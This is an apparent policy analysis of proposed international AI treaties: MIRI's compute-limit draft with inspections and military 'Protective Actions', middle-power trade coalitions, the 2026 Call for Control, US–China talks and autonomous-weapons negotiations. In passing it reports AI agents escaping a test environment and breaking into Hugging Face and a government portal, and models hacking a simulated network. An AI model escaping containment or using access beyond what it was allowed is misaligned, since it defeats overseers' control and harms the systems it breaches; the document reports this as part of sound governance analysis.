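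- Auditors who know the exact hardware and software setup can reproduce a model's answers bit for bit, which makes it harder for an operator to disguise other work as small calculation errors.

These are promising research results, but they have yet to prove themselves against a government that is determined to cheat.

Companies in other countries have an additional reason to worry about their secrets, because the agency must pass everything it learns to the United States and China without filtering it. A French or Korean company that trained a medium-sized model would have to trust both superpowers with information about its methods, while its own government would have no equivalent right to information about American or Chinese methods.

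The system also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. Scher and colleagues thought so in August 2025, but warned that inspections would become harder if that changed. In AISI's tests, the Astra models have since broken into a well-defended simulated network without human help, which suggests that the assumption may already be false for hacking. A treaty that began now would probably have to monitor how people use the best existing models, which is much more intrusive than checking for training runs.

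### Who decides and who joins

The coalition's Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, which can admit others later. It sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of the technical agency. The Council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the agency's decisions. Amendments take effect for every party as soon as the Council agrees on them. Other countries can suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, and the Council may invite some of them to its discussions.

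Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that it can react quickly and that no agreement would work without both superpowers. The small Council also means that either superpower could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because the Council must approve these inspections by consensus. The draft models the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. A similar rule would not work in a two-member Council but might in one with ten members.

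Countries that join can keep buying AI chips, and the agency will normally approve the sales. MIRI also suggests offering them time on the coalition's computers for socially useful work, and giving poorer members technical support and help with monitoring costs. The Council's members fund the agency's regular budget. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

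Countries that refuse to join cannot normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. The coalition could also ban imports of their AI services, restrict their supplies of raw materials and impose sanctions. These countries could still rent chips in member countries under monitoring, unless the coalition stopped this too. MIRI expects their own stock of chips to shrink as the hardware wears out, but that would take a long time. In the earlier example of a complete cut-off, about 3,500 of 4,096 chips still worked after three years, and 4,096 chips can carry out a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a week. Refusing to sell new chips would therefore not prevent a country with an existing centre from breaking the limit.

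The offer is probably good enough for a country that mainly wants to use AI, especially if it trades heavily with both superpowers. It is worse for countries that supply the industry. The Council must agree unanimously before anyone sells chipmaking machines, even to another member. So the Netherlands would need permission from both the United States and China to export ASML's products, and would lose much of the bargaining power that makes it important in AI. It would have a strong reason to ask for a seat on the Council before joining, or to help write a treaty that the superpowers did not initiate.

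### Sanctions, sabotage and force

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

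Force is meant to be a last resort after measures such as sanctions and visa bans, except in an emergency. The attacking country must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each attack, but because it decides by consensus, a superpower could presumably block a finding against itself. *Article XII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, also requires the Council to report to a conference of all the parties, which would at least give other countries a place to object.

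These powers extend to countries that never signed. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so the coalition could treat a non-member that trained a large but ordinary language model as a legitimate target. Scher and colleagues base this on the right to self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but that right applies after an armed attack, and many governments would reject the claim that a training run justifies a strike.

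The threat would be credible against most countries but much less so against the two that lead the coalition. If China broke the rules, the United States would have few options beyond those it has under MAIM, and they would carry the same danger of war. The treaty would still improve on MAIM by setting a published limit and putting inspectors on site, which would give rivals the obvious moment to act that critics say MAIM lacks.

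### Other compute treaties

Most proposals for a treaty on advanced AI set a compute threshold, but they differ in how they treat training runs above it. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, would ban those runs, as MIRI would, but their treaty is much less developed. It commits the parties to make emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the cap, but leaves the agency's design for later. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, which gives ordinary members a more frequent role than MIRI's conference, held every three years.

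*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty instead. Developers could train models above the threshold if they accepted audits of the models, their security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable.

A conditional treaty requires much less of governments at the start, because companies can continue developing models until an institute finds a problem. But it relies heavily on the tests. If they miss a dangerous ability, or detect it only after someone has copied the model, the pause comes too late. MIRI's draft avoids this risk by stopping development well below the frontier, but it would also block many harmless models. Governments seem more likely to sign a conditional treaty, and it is the better choice if the institutes can be trusted to give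 enough warning.

### How a treaty could end

A temporary halt needs some way of deciding when it is over. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defined success and ended once it was achieved. Their rules on ending mostly cover how a dissatisfied country may leave.

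Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a compute limit, and considers what could trigger an increase. A good trigger should reflect the real level of risk, be easy to verify, leave countries some freedom and have worked in earlier treaties. No candidate does well on all four, in Finke's judgement:

| Trigger | Reflects real risk | Easy to verify | Leaves countries free | Precedent |
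|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The trigger that best reflects the risk, that AI has become safe enough, is also the vaguest. Governments could ask a council of experts to judge whether it had been met, but might disagree with the answer. They could instead require a technical result, such as a capable model that withstands every attempt to make it produce harmful output. Companies would then work hard to pass that test, regardless of how well it measured the danger.

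Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would have to cover AI outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first agreed to do research and adopted binding limits later. Finke's treaty would instead impose the limit from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing it to be agreed later.

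MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after years of success in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the aims people intend), along with controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI. But the treaty text doesn't include these conditions, so in practice the limits would last until both superpowers agreed to change them, and either one could keep the ban in force indefinitely. Under Finke's design, by contrast, a country that wanted to resume could refuse every proposed condition and any extension until the treaty expired.

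The rules for leaving early differ just as much. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre so far. The other members could then respond before a country outside the treaty caught up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and the country remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves.

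A middle power might have to comply with that, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so. Past treaties are not encouraging. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, and Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, before it expired. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently disable the other's chips. Those might work, but a government that refuses foreign inspectors is very unlikely to let a rival disable its chips.

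### Getting governments to agree

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In mid-2025 neither superpower was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. They expect this to change if leaders come to believe there is even a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and they point out that the risks governments tolerate from nuclear power stations are far smaller.

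In the meantime they propose building up to the treaty in stages. The superpowers would first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems each year and warn each other before very large training runs. They would adopt binding limits only after testing inspections of each other's chips. Official US–China talks have not gone beyond the early stages.

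Most of these steps would be useful even without a treaty, because they reduce the chance that either side mistakes an ordinary project for a rush to build superintelligence. But taking them gradually conflicts with MIRI's own warning about delay. In a 2026 MIRI paper, Peter Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, algorithms improve and companies release models that can automate AI research. He recommends starting now on chip tracking, verification technology and information sharing between the two countries, none of which requires a decision to stop.

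The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be among those who have to stop under such a treaty. Finke reports that, at the World Economic Forum in 2026, both said they would prefer slower progress but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

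## A treaty begun by other countries

MIRI's treaty can begin only when both superpowers want it. Amadori and colleagues had argued that middle powers cannot stop the AI race individually. In a second paper from 2025, they propose a binding agreement through which a group of middle powers might stop it, and which these countries could start without the United States or China. The agreement would make it increasingly disadvantageous for the superpowers to stay outside. It would take its limits and inspections from an existing design, such as articles IV to IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues.

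In *The Three Filters*, Amadori puts an agreement ahead of technical work on safety. He argues that developers cut corners because they fear a rival will finish first, and he expects this to continue until everyone can be confident that nobody is trying to build superintelligence. Amadori works for ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group.

### Trade rules and penalties

Once the agreement was in force, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members. They would also restrict imports of AI services, which would reduce outsiders' revenue. An American company, for example, would struggle to sell its chatbot or coding agent inside the coalition.

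Older treaties treat outsiders in a similar way. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade certain chemicals with non-members, and the NPT requires inspections when its members supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons. Controls on software have less precedent. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the question of when export controls apply to algorithms, training data and models has become central only in the past decade.

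A country that continued dangerous AI research outside the inspection system would face stronger export controls, then targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would state in advance which research triggers which penalty, so outsiders would know the limits. Because all members would act at the same time, a government that wanted to retaliate would have to do so against the whole coalition.

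The limits would be difficult to set. If the coalition adopted MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese companies would already be in breach, and members would immediately have to punish some of their largest trading partners. A higher ceiling would give everyone more time, but the coalition would have no inspectors in American or Chinese data centres to report when a company exceeded the limit.

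### The claim of self-defence

The most drastic clause would treat extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let members claim a right to use force in extreme cases. Amadori and colleagues expect the leader's advantage to keep growing, so they think a country that waited to be attacked would be too late to resist.

The UN Charter makes this claim very hard to defend. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers think a country may also strike first when an attack is imminent. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a need so urgent that it leaves no time to deliberate. A training run that lasts months and may produce nothing dangerous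 does not meet that test.

Under a looser reading, which the British government has endorsed, it matters whether the victim will have another chance to defend itself. This is close to Amadori and colleagues' argument, but it still assumes that somebody is preparing an attack. A company training a model may not intend any attack, even if the model could escape its control. The nearest precedent is also discouraging. When Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

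Members cannot give themselves the right to use force against non-members by writing it into their treaty, because a treaty does not bind countries that have not joined and the UN Charter overrides any agreement that conflicts with it. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto this. The economic penalties are much easier to justify legally. They might break trade rules, but World Trade Organization (WTO) rules include exceptions for essential security interests.

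### Who would have to join

The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, signing would show that a country was willing to take part without committing it to a trade war it could not win.

The governments that endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026 are a natural group to test against these thresholds. The Call asks for safety tests, common standards and a possible international institution, but it has no legal force, and the governments have promised nothing of this kind. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight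 of frontier AI models* (2026).

On World Bank figures for 2024, at market exchange rates, the 20 countries have a combined GDP of about $16.8 trillion and 492 million people:

GDP: 16.8 ÷ 111.3 ≈ 15 percent

Population: 0.492 ÷ 8.14 ≈ 6 percent

They are therefore about $5.5 trillion and 1.14 billion people short. The table shows what various additions would do.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Thresholds met |
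|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries | 15% | 6% | Neither |
| With Japan and Britain | 22% | 8% | GDP |
| With the rest of the EU | 24% | 9% | GDP |
| With India | 19% | 24% | Population |
| With Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh | 19% | 20% | Population, barely |
| With India and Japan | 22% | 25% | Both |

The GDP condition is easier to meet, since two large rich countries would be enough. Meeting the population condition depends mostly on India. Without India, the group would need all five of the next most populous countries other than the superpowers, and would exceed the threshold by less than 20 million people. If the treaty measured GDP at purchasing-power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, India's share would more than double, and India alone might be enough to meet both conditions.

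India could therefore demand major concessions in return for joining. Russia had similar leverage over the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which could take effect only if countries producing a set share of rich-country emissions ratified it. Once the United States had refused, that share could not be reached without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the WTO.

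The thresholds also do not measure how much pressure the coalition could apply. India, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Brazil, Canada and Australia would meet both of them without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, whose companies make equipment and parts that AI developers cannot easily buy elsewhere. A third condition, based on the share of the chip supply that members control, would measure this better. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a similar condition. It could take effect only after countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals had ratified it.

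### What the coalition could withhold

| Source of leverage | Main holders | Endorsed the Call at its launch | When it would hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan | Netherlands | Within months if servicing stops, otherwise years | The machines contain American parts |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | No | Within months | Micron, an American company, also makes it |
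| Chip manufacturing | Taiwan | No | Within months | Taiwan relies on American protection |
| Customers | EU, India, Japan | Part of the EU | Within months | Customers lose the services too |
| Data-centre sites | UAE, Norway, Canada, Australia | All four | At once for existing sites, years for new ones | American companies can build elsewhere |

Memory is probably the best of these. Every advanced AI chip needs it, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the supply. A halt in deliveries would soon reduce the number of new chips, but it would not stop those already running.

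The Netherlands has less freedom than ASML's monopoly suggests, because American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad, as Brookings notes. Washington can use those rules to block a Dutch sale, but not to force one. It could still withhold the American parts that ASML needs, in which case neither side would get new machines. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the American controls on China had already drawn in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, and that both still resist parts of them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that frequent changes in Washington's chip policy disrupt its allies' plans, particularly those of the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. These allies have a grievance, but they may not want to start a much larger dispute over it.

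An embargo would also fall mainly on the United States, because China already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines or Nvidia's best chips. Unless China joined early, American officials could argue with some justification that the coalition favoured China.

Leverage of this kind does not last. In their earlier paper, Amadori and colleagues themselves expected the superpowers to replace foreign chip suppliers within a few years. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use or threaten to use its leverage only once, because providers will then look elsewhere. These are reasons to impose one large embargo early, but the treaty's penalties begin small, which gives the target time to prepare. Forethought, which prefers bargaining with Washington, recommends building factories, robots, batteries and chips, because powerful AI will need all of them.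 A country could withhold these later, but they take years to build.

### Market access in return for tests

In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed a milder plan, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. Middle powers would let AI companies sell in their combined markets only if the companies met common safety requirements, including tests before release and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities, pool money for safety research and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to agree on these plans, and on red lines for frontier development, before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

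They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. On the same World Bank figures, these countries have about 28 percent of the world's GDP, slightly more than the United States, and 29 percent of its population. The group would meet both of Amadori and colleagues' conditions, and it is home to the main makers of memory chips and chipmaking machines. LaForge and Orr ask much less of these countries, since a company can pass an audit without giving up its most profitable work.

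A company will accept the tests if:

Profit from the coalition's markets > cost of the tests and of any delay

This would probably hold for most companies, because the fixed cost of testing is small compared with the profit from so many customers. But a company could launch elsewhere first, as Meta did with its social network Threads, which reached the EU in December 2023, five months after the United States. The White House could also interfere, as it reportedly did in September when Britain wanted to test unreleased models.

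Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, is sceptical of attempts to control American developers through foreign markets. He points to the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement has slipped repeatedly, and expects developers to appeal to the US government whenever a rule becomes a real burden. He thinks the method works best when technical officials settle the rules before politicians notice, and that AI is now far too prominent for that. This is a good reason to expect weak rules, but even weak rules could produce audits and incident reports, which would help governments even if they never blocked a product.

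The plan's more serious limit is that it covers only models that somebody wants to sell. A company could use a dangerous model privately for its own research and release a safer one abroad. LaForge and Orr's plan would therefore do much more about misuse by customers than about the race to superintelligence that Amadori and colleagues want to stop.

### Pressure, dependence and time

The easiest way for the United States to defeat a coalition would be to deal with its members one at a time. It took this approach after the International Criminal Court opened in 2002 without its support, asking governments individually to promise not to hand over American citizens to the court. About 100 agreed, and many that refused lost military aid.

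Middle powers are at least as exposed today. Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, and 11 of the 20 countries that first endorsed the Call are American allies in NATO. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) predicts that promises meant to avoid American tariffs and export controls will continue to shape European AI policy. These promises include buying large numbers of American AI chips and investing hundreds of billions of euros in the United States.

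Leicht calls the proposal "admirably honest" about what stopping the superpowers would take, but thinks it shows that the task is impossible. He argues that it gives governments no way to back down, richly rewards any that defect, and would have them use their scarce leverage on a global cause when they need it for themselves. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage, but says that using it would be economically suicidal.

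The paper concedes that the first version does not deal with American pressure on individual members. It suggests very heavy penalties for leaving, but these would also deter countries from joining. A fund that compensates whichever member Washington singles out might be better. If tariffs cost Denmark 2 percent of its GDP, or about $8.6 billion, a coalition that just met the GDP threshold could replace the money with 0.04 percent of its combined GDP. The fund could not replace American military protection, which matters more to Estonia or Latvia.

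The authors say the treaty needs governments that firmly believe in the danger. They think a government would be hard to bribe if it expected superintelligence to leave its country under United States control even in the best case. That is probably true, but few governments seem to expect this. Stanford FSI finds that middle powers' debates about AI sovereignty are mostly about dependence and rarely about shared catastrophes. A government that fears domination more than extinction might also prefer its own nuclear weapons to a coalition that limits its freedom.

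Experience with export controls suggests that members would cheat as well as leave. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom's list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged defection, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. In the early 1980s, companies in Japan and Norway sold it equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The coalition's controls would cover many fast-changing products, so they could easily fail in the same way. The coalition would apply the same rules to every non-member, so its controls might at least seem fairer than those aimed at one rival, which SIPRI says undermine the legitimacy of export control in general.

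By limiting imports, members would also deliberately cut themselves off from services they depend on, a wider loss than the June suspension caused. Open-weight models they had already downloaded would be only a temporary substitute. The treaty's entry condition would delay these losses until the coalition was large enough for them to achieve something. This would keep early signatories from having to act alone, but would not reduce what they lose once the treaty begins.

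Finally, the coalition may form too late. If American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses for a chance to win. The authors agree, and say this is why the plan includes the right to use force. One of them would be surprised if the coalition formed quickly enough to avoid using any of its penalties. In the worst case, they hope economic isolation would slow the superpowers long enough for middle powers to prepare military threats.

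This reply makes the plan more dangerous without making it much more credible. None of the 20 countries has nuclear weapons of its own. If a superpower would risk open war with its main rival over the race, as Amadori expects, it seems unlikely to give way to threats from much weaker countries.

### Treaties without the major powers

The ban on anti-personnel landmines is the quickest modern example of a treaty made without the major powers. In October 1996, Canada challenged other governments to sign a treaty within about a year. They signed in December 1997, and it took effect in March 1999, without the United States, Russia, China or India. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though they have risen since. The United States followed some of the rules for years without joining, but sent mines to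 Ukraine in 2024.

Even this treaty took 29 months from the first invitation, and it has proved fragile. In 2025, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Finland, Estonia and Latvia have endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has done less. In 2017, 122 countries voted for it, and it has been in force since January 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up a warhead because of it. Supporters say some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in the companies that make the weapons because of the treaty. Members also work together to help people harmed by nuclear tests.

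The difference between the mine ban and the nuclear ban has a lot to do with who benefits when a country complies. A government that clears its own minefields protects its own farmers regardless of what Russia does. Most members of the nuclear ban had no weapons to give up, and the danger to them comes from countries outside the treaty. Middle powers are in the same position with superintelligence, since a promise not to build it protects them very little if American and Chinese companies keep working on it.

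Amadori and colleagues try to solve this by putting pressure on outsiders. Neither ban uses trade to do that, but the Montreal Protocol did so successfully. Its members stopped trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and eventually every country in the United Nations joined. But the United States had supported that treaty from the start, and chemical companies could sell substitutes.

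## What governments have agreed so far

No government has yet accepted an international limit on how powerful an AI model may be. Existing agreements mostly call for testing, shared information and human control. Only the Council of Europe's convention creates legal duties.

| Text or forum | Who takes part | What it asks for | Binding? | How others would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
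| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission | Tests, common standards, perhaps a new institution | No | No procedure |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | Dozens of countries and international organisations | Cooperation on AI | No | No procedure |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | Shared evidence and discussion | No | Nothing to breach |
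| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Countries that ratify it, in Europe or elsewhere | Respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes | Members report to each other |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The United States and China | Exchange of views and warnings | No | Nothing published |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | 128 countries | Possible rules on weapons that choose their own targets | Not yet | Undecided |

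### The Call for Control

Finland and Norway launched the Call on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

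Under the Call, companies should have transparent safety protocols, test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region get scientific expertise and trustworthy evaluations. UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds.

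The text calls the tests "mandatory", but it addresses that demand to companies, and no endorser promises to pass a law requiring the tests. The text also sets no threshold or deadline.

The President of Finland published the official list of 20 countries on the day of the launch. They are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the UAE. Early reports gave other totals. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, gives 22 countries, but that is the number of leaders, including two from Finland and one from the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day after the launch. Another government may have joined by then, since the Call remains open.

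Several important middle powers stayed out. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* names India, Japan, South Korea and the UK, and suggests that India wanted to keep its options open. India has long argued that international rules must not make the gap between leaders and followers permanent. The Call says that oversight must not widen that gap, but this evidently did not persuade India to join. France also stayed out, although President Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN that same week.

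Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research organisation, welcomed the Call but wanted governments to act immediately on their own authority. He wanted them to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and ban companies from their markets if they fail basic safety requirements. In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries made more technical demands, reported in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, and an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents.

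The European Commission's position is not entirely clear. Its president endorsed the Call, which includes a possible new institution, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

### Summits, the United Nations and a convention

The New Delhi Declaration came out of the fourth international AI summit. The first, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, was about "safety", while the theme in India was "impact". The declaration is voluntary, as is a promise that leading AI companies made in Delhi to study the effects of AI. A columnist in Mint calls the declaration empty language that governments can sign without changing anything. The criticism is fair, but the summits have encouraged governments to set up public institutes that test models, and those institutes now work together in an international network.

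The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all UN members. The Assembly planned the first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. Neither body can give orders to a government or a company, and both deal only with non-military AI.

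On the day Finland and Norway launched the Call, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged AI companies and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work. The request is reasonable because companies hold much of the best evidence about new models, and the panel cannot require them to share it. A day later, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

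The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention becomes binding on the countries that ratify it once at least five have done so, including three Council members. These countries must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies' use of AI, but can choose how. They report regularly to a conference of all the countries that have ratified, which can discuss problems but cannot impose fines.

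The convention sets no limits on training. It does not cover national defence, lets members exempt national security activities and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet in use. A secret project to build superintelligence could therefore fall largely outside it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the convention's reach beyond Europe is also uneven. Eleven countries outside the Council, including the United States, helped negotiate the text. Five were Latin American, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. China did not take part.

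### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence", so the name does not mean that the talks are about AI far beyond human abilities. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry announced the same measures but still uses the term AI.

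The channel could stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether Washington had ordered the break-in. But neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer the call. The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. An AI incident could be a stolen model, a break-in by an agent or a market crash, and the two governments may disagree about which of these they have to report.

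The September agreement promised another exchange by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover ways of testing advanced models and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* says officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a formal session of the dialogue or a working channel.

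The meeting produced a spoken understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans. Bessent described it to CNBC the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xi's reported remarks call for human control of AI in general and do not mention military decisions.

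Bessent also gave two versions of the understanding. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Under the second, narrower version, a general could order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

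### AI in nuclear command

The clearest joint statement by the superpowers on this subject is from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin could have repeated it in the "peace declaration" they issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They said that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no commitment on AI in nuclear command. Putin said that the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

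Bessent's understanding would presumably cover a nuclear launch, since that is a major military action. It might not cover AI that detects incoming missiles or advises a president on whether to fire. An error by such a system could be just as dangerous, because a leader might have only minutes to question it.

Outsiders could hardly verify a promise about software inside a country's most secret systems. Governments might keep it anyway, since few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may be more willing to accept this, as the Soviet Union was when it built its "dead hand" system.

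### Talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules. The group left open whether the rules would be legally binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

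Campaigners wanted the conference to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). At least 50 countries, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, called for a strict timetable. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, and that Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding text (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

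Their number did not decide the outcome, because the treaty's 128 members act by consensus. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, says that Russian objections to the procedure forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, and that delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November. They agreed to keep working towards rules for another two years, but Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) points out that they did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

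The American positions in Geneva and Shenzhen that week conflict less than they seem to. A spoken understanding with China lets the US armed forces decide for themselves what human involvement means, while a binding protocol would give other countries a say in that decision.

Supporters of binding rules could write their own treaty outside the convention, as they did with landmines. That would probably be quicker, but the main producers of autonomous weapons could stay out. The UN institution proposed in the Call would involve the same trade-off. If it required every member's agreement, one country could stop it from setting a threshold, but without that requirement the superpowers might never join.

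### What middle powers have put into law

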